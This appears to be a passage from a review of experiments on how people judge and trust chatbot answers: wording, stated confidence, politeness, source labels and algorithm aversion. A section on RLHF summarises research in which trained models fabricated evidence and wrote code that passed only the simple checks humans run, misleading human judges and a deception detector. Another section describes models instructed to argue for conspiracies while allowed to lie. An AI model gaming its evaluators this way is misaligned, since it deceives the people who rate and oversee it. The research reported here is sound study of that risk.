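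Reliability may also vary within a single answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that the human writing a model learns from supports its output only where the corrections people made to that writing survive training. It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its details, such as who said something and in what words. The lawyers' invented cases fit this prediction, since the legal prose was convincing but the sources didn't exist. A user who judges a chatbot by its general explanations could easily overrate its citations.

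A different objection is that a source can be reliable without its user having any reason to think so. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but BonJour thought it irrational for him to believe this. A tenant who trusts a reliable chatbot because it writes well is in a similar position. The tenant's beliefs will mostly be true, but the tenant would have trusted an unreliable chatbot with the same style just as much. Someone who has seen the chatbot's good record on similar questions has a reason for trust that would disappear if the record got worse. That reason meets Magnus's demand for one that a person can explain, and it requires no theory of what the model understands. But the record supports trust only in the source as a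 whole, and doesn't help anyone identify the 5% of answers that are wrong.

How easily anyone can build a record of right and wrong answers depends on the kind of knowledge. People can check a fact by looking it up and a program by running it. Advice on arguing in court takes longer to check, because people have to follow it and win or lose, and they may lose for other reasons. Advice about experience is the hardest to check. Nobody can tell whether "you would be happy living above a bar" is right until the tenant has lived there. If Paul is right that some experiences change what people want, the tenant's tastes may by then differ from those they had when they asked.

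## Experiments that change how an answer is worded

A user who reads a single answer can't tell how much of their trust in it comes from its wording. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to read the same answer in different words. If one group trusts its version clearly more, the wording is the likely cause. This works only if nothing else differs between the versions, and it is hard to reword an answer without changing what it says.

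### Length and stated certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some got multiple-choice exam questions, in subjects such as high school physics and world history, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. All three models are now old. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, so they had to rely on the explanation.

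The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence in the same answers. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and scaled them to add up to one. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these numbers.

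| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people's calibration error came mostly from overconfidence. Some of this may be due to how the researchers chose the questions. They aimed for a roughly even spread of the model's internal confidence, from low to high, so participants saw more hard questions than ordinary users would. GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be as reliable as usual would therefore have looked overconfident.

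The gap in discrimination is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't depend on the share of right answers. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities did much better. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the usable information in those probabilities about which answers were wrong. Feeling knowledgeable about a topic didn't help people much either. Among people judging GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right on their own had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

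A second experiment varied the confidence and length of the model's explanations. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by the answer, and came in one of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, contained only the confidence phrase and the answer. Each participant saw all nine combinations across different questions.

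Both changes affected people's confidence in the answers. People trusted "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and bare statements least. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations of about a hundred words and 0.57 with the nine-word bare statements. The statistical test supported there being no real difference.

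The experiment changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. To get the unsure versions, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure, so it gave reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the answer is that they then share the same velocity. A short unsure explanation gave this answer, said the carts might have different velocities, and ended by naming another option as correct. A reader who lost confidence at that point was responding to a contradiction. A third experiment, with 81 people, partly addressed this problem by having the model rewrite its original explanation to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so their effect may come from the reasons as well as the length.

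### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to "I am not sure", a chatbot could use the phrase when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this from ratings they already had. They set confidence cut-offs for each model. For GPT-3.5, the rule was to use "not sure" for an internal confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for up to 75% and "sure" for anything higher. They then kept only the ratings in which the wording a participant had seen happened to match the rule.

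In the ratings the researchers kept, people's calibration error was 15 points for GPT-3.5, 23 for PaLM 2 and 11 for GPT-4o, lower than with ordinary explanations in every case. AUC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers had picked the cut-offs that gave the best scores on these same ratings, which inflated the improvement. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was still only 20 points and the AUC 0.65. No participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence throughout. After weeks of using one, people might depend on the phrases more or stop noticing them.

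Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. After rating each exam answer, participants chose an answer themselves, and they were right no more often in the ratings that fitted the rule. Across the exam experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A random pick among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so these participants had some relevant knowledge, but they were still less accurate than the model, even on questions where it was weak.

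Doubting an answer helps only people who have something better to rely on. A tenant who reads "I am not sure that the deadline is 21 days" can look up the statute, but participants in this experiment had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much the same warning would help someone who could look up the answer.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that a confidence score can improve decisions. They had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that displayed such a score. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20% when the scores were well calibrated, but by only 2%, which may have been chance, when they were badly calibrated. Participants accepted wrong recommendations because the scores were high and rejected right ones because the scores were low.

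The use of logic puzzles probably explains much of the difference between the two results. People can work through a puzzle without specialist knowledge, so a low confidence score gives them a reason to try it themselves. A displayed score is also more precise than a phrase like "somewhat sure". Since the experiment varied scores rather than wording, it is only indirect evidence about how prose affects people. Participants rated the system as more useful when its scores were well calibrated, but also when they were simply high. A developer who relied on such ratings would have a reason to make a system seem more confident than it should.

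### Conversational and polite answers

Wording can also make a chatbot seem more like a person. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant, and each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list. Every answer contained false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One example was the false claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news report). Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

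Liao and Sundar report in both a conference abstract and a later journal article that conversational answers raised trust, but the reason is less certain. The two versions describe the same design and the same number of participants. In the abstract, they credit a "social presence heuristic", roughly the sense of dealing with a social being. In the article, they conclude instead that conversation weakens the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to think of machines as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The experimenters could not vary either of these psychological processes directly.

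The experiment also tested a way to check the answers, modelled on how human fact-checkers work. Participants used one of four versions of the assistant, assigned at random. One showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one required people to click a button to check the answer before continuing, one made the button optional, and one had neither icon nor button. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked to check, not among those who saw only the warning icon. When clicking was optional, nearly half did.

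The optional button was assigned at random, but participants chose whether to click it. People who were already suspicious may have clicked more often, in which case the lower trust among those who clicked partly reflects their existing suspicion. Compulsory checking avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. All the answers were also false, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tool helps people tell false health claims from true ones or only makes them more suspicious of both.

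Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, included both right and wrong answers, and their results point in the opposite direction. They gave 196 students 30 hard multiple-choice questions. Sixty-eight students had a chatbot with a neutral tone, 52 had a polite one and 76 had none. The chatbot was simulated and displayed prepared answers word by word. It was wrong on nine randomly chosen questions, and each wrong answer matched one of the options. When asked who designed Hearst Castle in California, the neutral chatbot might correctly name the architect Julia Morgan, or it might wrongly name Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant who supposedly died penniless before the castle was finished. The polite version added phrases such as "with respect".

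Students with the polite chatbot accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for students with the neutral one. The two groups followed right answers at nearly the same rate, 0.62 for the polite group and 0.64 for the neutral group. The polite group scored 69% on the quiz and the neutral group 68%, while students without a chatbot scored 39%. The polite group also reported more mental effort, which Pak and colleagues take as a sign that these students read the answers more attentively.

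The students were probably less sceptical than these acceptance rates suggest. If the neutral group had followed only 64% of the chatbot's 21 right answers, they would have needed to get about 77% of the other nine questions right, against the chatbot's advice, to score 68%. That is very unlikely for students who would have scored about 39% without help. The figures make sense if they are shares of all 30 questions, which would mean that the neutral group accepted about seven and a half of the nine wrong answers (83%) and the polite group accepted six (67%).

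This correction would also change the study's measure of discrimination, which has the same scale as AUC. The published values are 0.79 for the neutral group and 0.80 for the polite group, but applying the standard formula to the corrected group averages gives roughly 0.64 and 0.73. The neutral group would then have been almost as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones as the participants who judged GPT-3.5, and politeness would have helped considerably more than the published values indicate.

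It is less clear that politeness itself helped. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ended by saying that his contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", an odd phrase that hints the story might need checking. The polite answers may have worked because they read less smoothly or sounded less certain. Pak and colleagues suggest that people may also have looked more closely at a polite chatbot because it was unfamiliar. The polite answers were about ten words longer, but the evidence from exam questions suggests that extra length should have raised confidence, if it had any effect.

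The experiments by Liao and Sundar and by Pak and colleagues may agree more than their titles suggest. A conversational answer seems tailored to the person who asked, and may give them less reason to think of its source as a machine. A phrase like "with respect" in an encyclopedia entry can instead draw attention to the wording. The measures also differed, as Liao and Sundar asked how credible people found the information, while Pak and colleagues recorded which answers people chose. When Pak and colleagues asked about trust, the polite and neutral groups did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect on reliance.

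### Fluent arguments for true and false claims

Researchers can also judge how much style matters by leaving the style to the model and varying whether it argues for something true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

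The models both raised and lowered belief in the conspiracy substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model had argued for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than did people whose model had argued against it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards.

Fluent wording doesn't explain all of this. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracies became much less effective, although nothing suggests that its prose got worse. Much of the effect must therefore have come from false or misleading evidence. Readers who can't check a claim respond to what look like good reasons, which can include invented documents and statistics, and these would remain if an editor removed every confident phrase.

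Arguments against a conspiracy did have some advantages over arguments for it. They produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the arguments for it. Talking to a model that argued against the conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while talking to one that argued for it had little effect on them. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. What a developer allows a model to argue may therefore affect people's beliefs more than the model's tone does.

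### How training can reward convincing wording

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write confident explanations of answers in which they have little internal confidence. One is that once an answer is in the text, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Their experiment encouraged this, since they gave the model its answer and asked it to explain its choice. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

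This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted scores. The process rewards predicted human approval, even though the developer wants correct answers. If raters tend to miss mistakes in long or assertive answers, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly, and training will produce more of them even if no one intends it.

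In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people in practice. They used two small models of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and gave an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained each model further and had people judge its output from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program.

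For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they first watched people check code and found that people ran only two or three simple tests. So the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

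| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward model, people judging the reading task did worse than chance. They also became more confident in their wrong verdicts, but the confidence figures are not true probabilities because the payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%.

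Training changed more than the models' style. The reading model picked out favourable evidence or made it up, and built arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its incorrect programs sometimes passed every test the judge had written. Plainer wording would not have exposed these errors. A method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity also failed to expose them. The method had been nearly perfect on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on these models.

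These models were small by current standards, and the rewards were crude. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests, so they could have rewarded correctness directly. The results show that approval and correctness can diverge in training, but they don't show how far this has happened in any current model. The risk is greatest where the only available judge is a person in a hurry, as with much ordinary advice.

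### When readers can check

Most of these experiments kept people from looking anything up. This suits a study of wording, because someone who finds the right answer elsewhere no longer needs to judge by style. But it means the measured effects apply to people who don't check the answer. A confident tone might make no difference to a tenant who planned to check the statute, or it might persuade them not to.

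The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code and write their own tests, but they still approved more wrong programs after the model was trained. They could check the programs only partially, and training had favoured programs that passed simple checks. They also had only ten minutes, and the result might have been different with an hour.

Professionals have more knowledge to check an answer against. Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, propose that eloquent explanations can make experts less vigilant, and describe an experiment that comes closer than most to isolating fluency. An AI system gives experts the same analysis, with the same logical error planted in it, in more or less polished prose. If polish makes experts miss the error, the reason can't be that they lacked the knowledge to find it. The abstract describes the design and expected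 contributions but gives no results, so the effect of eloquence on experts remains a hypothesis here.

Style may still matter when ordinary users have tools for checking answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people such tools and found that a warmer chatbot led them to agree with more of its wrong answers. The decision to check depended on the user.

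## Experiments on the confidence and understanding people attribute to AI

The experiments on wording changed the answer but not its source. Researchers can also keep the behaviour identical and tell people in one case that it comes from a person and in another that it comes from a machine. If people then judge the machine differently, this must be because of what they already believe about machines. Other researchers ask people whether they think a model has intelligence or feelings, then check whether those who say yes rely on it more.

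### How confident a machine seems

When a friend tells the tenant that the deadline is 21 days, the tenant can also judge how sure the friend is, partly from how quickly the friend answered. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how people judge how sure a machine is. They ran seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each.

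In the first experiment, participants looked at two squares of visual noise and picked the one that hid a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed in every choice. The researchers had simulated both from the same earlier participant's results, so they were equally accurate and fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence about nine points higher.

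Later experiments varied the task and the description of the machine. In the second experiment, both agents were as accurate as a neural network and answered in about a quarter of a second. The third removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm", so the agents differed only in their labels.

| Experiment | Task | Machine | Machine's rated confidence | Person's rated confidence |
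|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a pattern, at human speed | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | Finding a pattern, at machine speed | Robot | 64 | 52 |
| 3 | Finding a pattern, at machine speed | Algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| 4 | Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| 6 | Naming the emotion on a face | Algorithm | 70 | 70 |

The ratings were sensible in other ways. In the first experiment, participants gave correct choices an average rating of 55 and wrong ones 45, a difference only slightly larger than the one between robot and person. They rated correct choices higher when the pattern was easier to see, but not wrong ones, which is also how people usually rate confidence in their own choices. They also took fast choices as a sign of confidence, slightly more for the robot than for the person. Speed is a reasonable cue with people, who tend to hesitate when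 they are unsure. It could mislead users who apply it to chatbots, because the speed of a reply also depends on its length and on how busy the company's servers are.

Participants rated how sure the agent seemed, which can differ from how sure they were that it was right. But they also rated the machine as more competent and more trustworthy than the equally accurate person in every experiment that compared the two, except the one on emotions.

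The fifth experiment tested whether people act on this preference. Participants looked for the pattern themselves, saw the choice of another person or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. They switched more often when the algorithm disagreed with them than when the person did, although the two advisers were equally accurate. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The statistical model implies that participants switched in about 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of those with the person, but the paper reports an overall switching rate of only 30%. Participants didn't rate the advisers' confidence in this experiment, so the results can't show that they followed the algorithm because it seemed more confident.

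With emotions, the overall difference in rated confidence disappeared. Participants gave a higher rating to whichever agent they watched second. The algorithm got 71 against the person's 67 when it came second, and the person got 73 against the algorithm's 69 when the order was reversed. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make odd choices improved participants' opinion of the algorithm. A simpler explanation is that ratings rose as the experiment went on.

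The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy could cause the difference. Participants watched two algorithms make 44 choices each and saw whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase, without feedback, both were right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the confidence of the previously better algorithm at 59 and the other at 55. This shows that believing an agent to be accurate can make it seem more confident, but not that such beliefs explain the whole gap between machines and people, because both agents were algorithms and the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment. People may hold stronger beliefs about machines in general than they can form in 44 trials.

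None of these agents wrote sentences: five of the seven experiments used the hidden pattern, and even in the population task the agent only picked a country. The results therefore show what people assume about a machine that gives no indication of its own certainty. A chatbot's wording gives people much more information about its certainty, and the phrase "I am not sure" clearly lowers their confidence in its answers. Nobody has shown whether people still assume a machine is confident once it expresses doubt.

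### Intelligence, feelings and trust

People also form views about what kind of mind, if any, a model has. Studies usually find that people perceive minds along two separate dimensions. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, call these intelligence (abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory) and experience (feelings such as fear, pleasure and hope). They tested whether attributing each to a model is associated with taking its advice.

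The researchers recruited 410 American adults, matching the US population in age and gender. Participants compared the populations of 40 pairs of countries. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices shown actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control their accuracy. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for each of 20 mental states from 1 to 100.

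In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT at 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience on average. When ChatGPT's choice differed from theirs, they switched to it 58% of the time. People who rated it as more intelligent switched more often. Among people who gave it similar intelligence ratings, those who rated it higher for experience switched somewhat less often. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, and so trust it less on factual questions. They note that the pattern might differ for advice on relationships or mental health, which they didn't test.

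In a separate question, participants rated on a 100-point scale whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About 43% gave the lowest possible rating, and half gave 6 or less. People who gave higher ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general, but they didn't take its advice more often. The trust ratings alone would have suggested that seeing a model as conscious makes people rely on it.

These correlations don't show that attributing intelligence to a model makes people follow its advice. Someone who has had many good answers from ChatGPT may both think it intelligent and take its advice. The participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highest relied on its advice most, but following it didn't improve accuracy in this task. The advice was right 62% of the time and participants were right 63% of the time before they saw it, so each was right in about half of the disagreements. Participants'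 accuracy after the advice was still 63%. Those who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to take it, probably because they couldn't tell how good it was.

Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, tried to make an AI seem more understanding. They gave 462 working adults six population questions with advice from the AI. For one randomly chosen group, the AI acknowledged the participant's view, called their answer understandable and presented its recommendation with that answer in mind. The other group got the same recommendations in a neutral form. The AI always recommended the option that the participant had not chosen, so it was right whenever they were wrong. The more understanding version raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 80% when the AI was right and by about 50% when it was wrong. The difference between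 these increases could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that people used the advice more selectively.

This result is consistent with the finding about experience, because an AI can seem to grasp a person's reasoning without seeming to feel anything. The two versions also differed in warmth and level of detail, so the study can't show that perceived understanding alone made people switch.

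All ratings of this kind need careful interpretation. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that people who describe a chatbot as conscious in the same words may be pretending, expressing a belief or suffering from a delusion. Similarly, a participant who rates ChatGPT's capacity for hope at 30 may believe it has a little of that capacity, or may be unsure what the question means.

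### Whether fluency causes people to credit models with reasoning

One explanation for these attributions is that people infer a mind from fluent, responsive writing. *LLMorphism* (2026) argues that they tend to do this because only humans produced flexible and meaningful language for most of history. ELIZA's users seem to fit this account. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary a text's fluency and see whether the attributions change.

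In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) claim their data show that people falsely attribute genuine, human-like causal reasoning to language models "due to output fluency". They cite tests from 2024 in which models lacked this ability.

Their data don't support that claim. In total, 154 people made 918 judgments of short news texts, some written by people and some by models. Participants used sliders to indicate whether a person or a machine had written each text, whether it was real or fake news, and how well they knew the topic. Nobody asked them whether a text's author could reason about causes. They might well have assumed so when a text looked human-written, but then they would have been attributing causal reasoning to an imagined person, not to a model.

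The study didn't measure fluency either. Loth and colleagues infer its effect mainly from GPT-4's result. On a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), GPT-4's texts scored 0.20, while those of the next most human-looking model scored 0.44. But GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47, and it is unlikely to be so much less fluent. The researchers say their causal claims are hypotheses to test in randomised experiments.

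In a suitable experiment, researchers would give readers the same causal explanation in smoother or rougher prose, tell them a model wrote it, and ask them to predict how well the model would handle a new causal problem. Comparing the predictions with the model's results would also show whether readers had overestimated the model. Tests of models from 2024 can't show whether readers overestimate current ones.

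The way models are presented also affects what people attribute to them, even when the models' fluency stays the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more developed mental capacities than other participants did, including capacities the video hadn't mentioned. They also judged the models more human-like.

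### How beliefs about the source affect agreement

People's beliefs about who wrote an answer may also affect whether they agree with it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), by a Google DeepMind researcher and two academics, collected answers from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 to 60 dilemmas. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Some dilemmas had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The most personal ones asked about harming someone directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the trolley.

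Another 230 people each read roughly 46 answers. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, with a small payment for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% with the newer model. On the personal dilemmas, they agreed with the newer model more often than with people. But overall they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whatever the true source.

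Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI. However, participants were guessing who wrote each answer, so they may have attributed answers to an AI because they disliked them. Participants were more likely to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest a calculation of costs and benefits, and in some of the answers these words also made them more likely to guess that an AI was the author. Yet the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several. The study used old models and data from 2024, and the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance.

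To find out whether beliefs about a source change people's opinions, researchers have to assign those beliefs at random. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) did this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. For each dilemma, participants compared advice from the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, with advice from GPT-4. They found GPT-4's advice more useful in 53.7% of cases when the sources were hidden and in 46.8% when the sources were truthfully labeled. Both groups read the same advice, so the labels caused the difference.

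A third group saw only the dilemmas and wanted advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Much of this reluctance may disappear once people can read the advice, but the groups also answered different questions. The third group said whose advice they would want, while the other two judged which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is much smaller, but the evidence for it is firmer.

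### Crediting AI with too little

Researchers studied reluctance to follow machines well before modern chatbots. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines this "algorithm aversion" as a tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they clearly outperform human judgment, and notes that it is often stronger among experts. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

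Two large reviews have tried to work out when people prefer AI to humans and when they avoid it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a slight aversion to AI on average, 0.21 of a standard deviation, which varied with the subject and the name researchers gave the AI. Jackson Lu and colleagues combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu says that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human.

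This rule fits much of the newer evidence. Participants favoured the machine for finding patterns or comparing populations, and most wanted a human's advice on moral dilemmas. The rule fits the emotion task less well. If participants thought the algorithm was no better than a person at reading faces, they should have preferred the person, but they rated the two as equally confident, competent and trustworthy.

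Aversion to algorithms can also exist without changing people's decisions. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both equally often. The aversion would not have shown up if the experiment had recorded only their choices.

People can decline a machine's advice without underestimating what it can do. Someone may think that a chatbot gives excellent moral advice and still want to hear from a human. Under-ascription means crediting a system with less understanding of a subject than its performance supports. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) treats it as the opposite of seeing models as human. Some people take fluent writing as proof of beliefs and feelings, while others conclude that models understand nothing because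 they predict the next word. Lin thinks both groups confuse competence, the ability to do a task, with agency, which involves having beliefs and intentions. He suggests asking which tasks a system can reliably perform.

Lin also argues that people who dismiss models as "just autocomplete" confuse how developers train a model with what the finished product can do. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Someone who knew only that the underlying model predicted tokens would have badly underestimated the system. The tenant could likewise underestimate a chatbot that looks up the statute before answering.

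Lin argues from examples and doesn't measure how many people underestimate models or how much they lose by it. One of his examples suggests the loss could be large. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors with access evidently didn't get the full benefit of the model, though they may have asked it poor questions rather than underestimated it. In a later trial with the same cases, doctors and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a summary comparing their views. The doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

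## Experiments in which the model gives wrong answers

Researchers often make a chatbot's advice wrong on purpose to find out whether people judge it well or accept it without thinking. Both kinds of people follow good advice, so researchers can tell them apart only when the advice is wrong.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which participants received a mixture of right and wrong advice while solving puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The first answer that comes to mind on these puzzles is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone on seven puzzles, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made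 the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

Participants who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the tempting wrong answer without help. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

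The chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. About half of its advice was right, so this group got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than without the chatbot. Because their confidence rose more than their accuracy, their overconfidence grew from about 20 points to 26.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They accept that it can be the best choice when the AI is better at the task. However, they didn't observe scrutiny directly. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was convinced would have given the same answer as one who copied it. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they also argue that AI has become a third system of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, but seven puzzles and one chatbot are not enough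 to support such a broad claim.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes them less willing to do this. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films. One was about Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and another was about the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely write such details down, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them.

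The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a fairly weak model that got almost every question wrong. Stronger models did much better. In the sample answers printed in the paper, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash match the answer key on five of the six questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three. All three failed to identify the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a blue Toyota Aygo. The experiments therefore show what people do when they get a wrong answer, but not how often current assistants give one.

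In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored wrong answers instead. In that study, "I don't know" made up 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it.

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. On average, people were overconfident by about two points without AI and about 66 with it.

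The fall in correct answers shows that some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right. If people had followed the AI only on questions they would otherwise have left blank, they would have got just as many right as before. Abandoning their own answers in this way is unusual, because in earlier research people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

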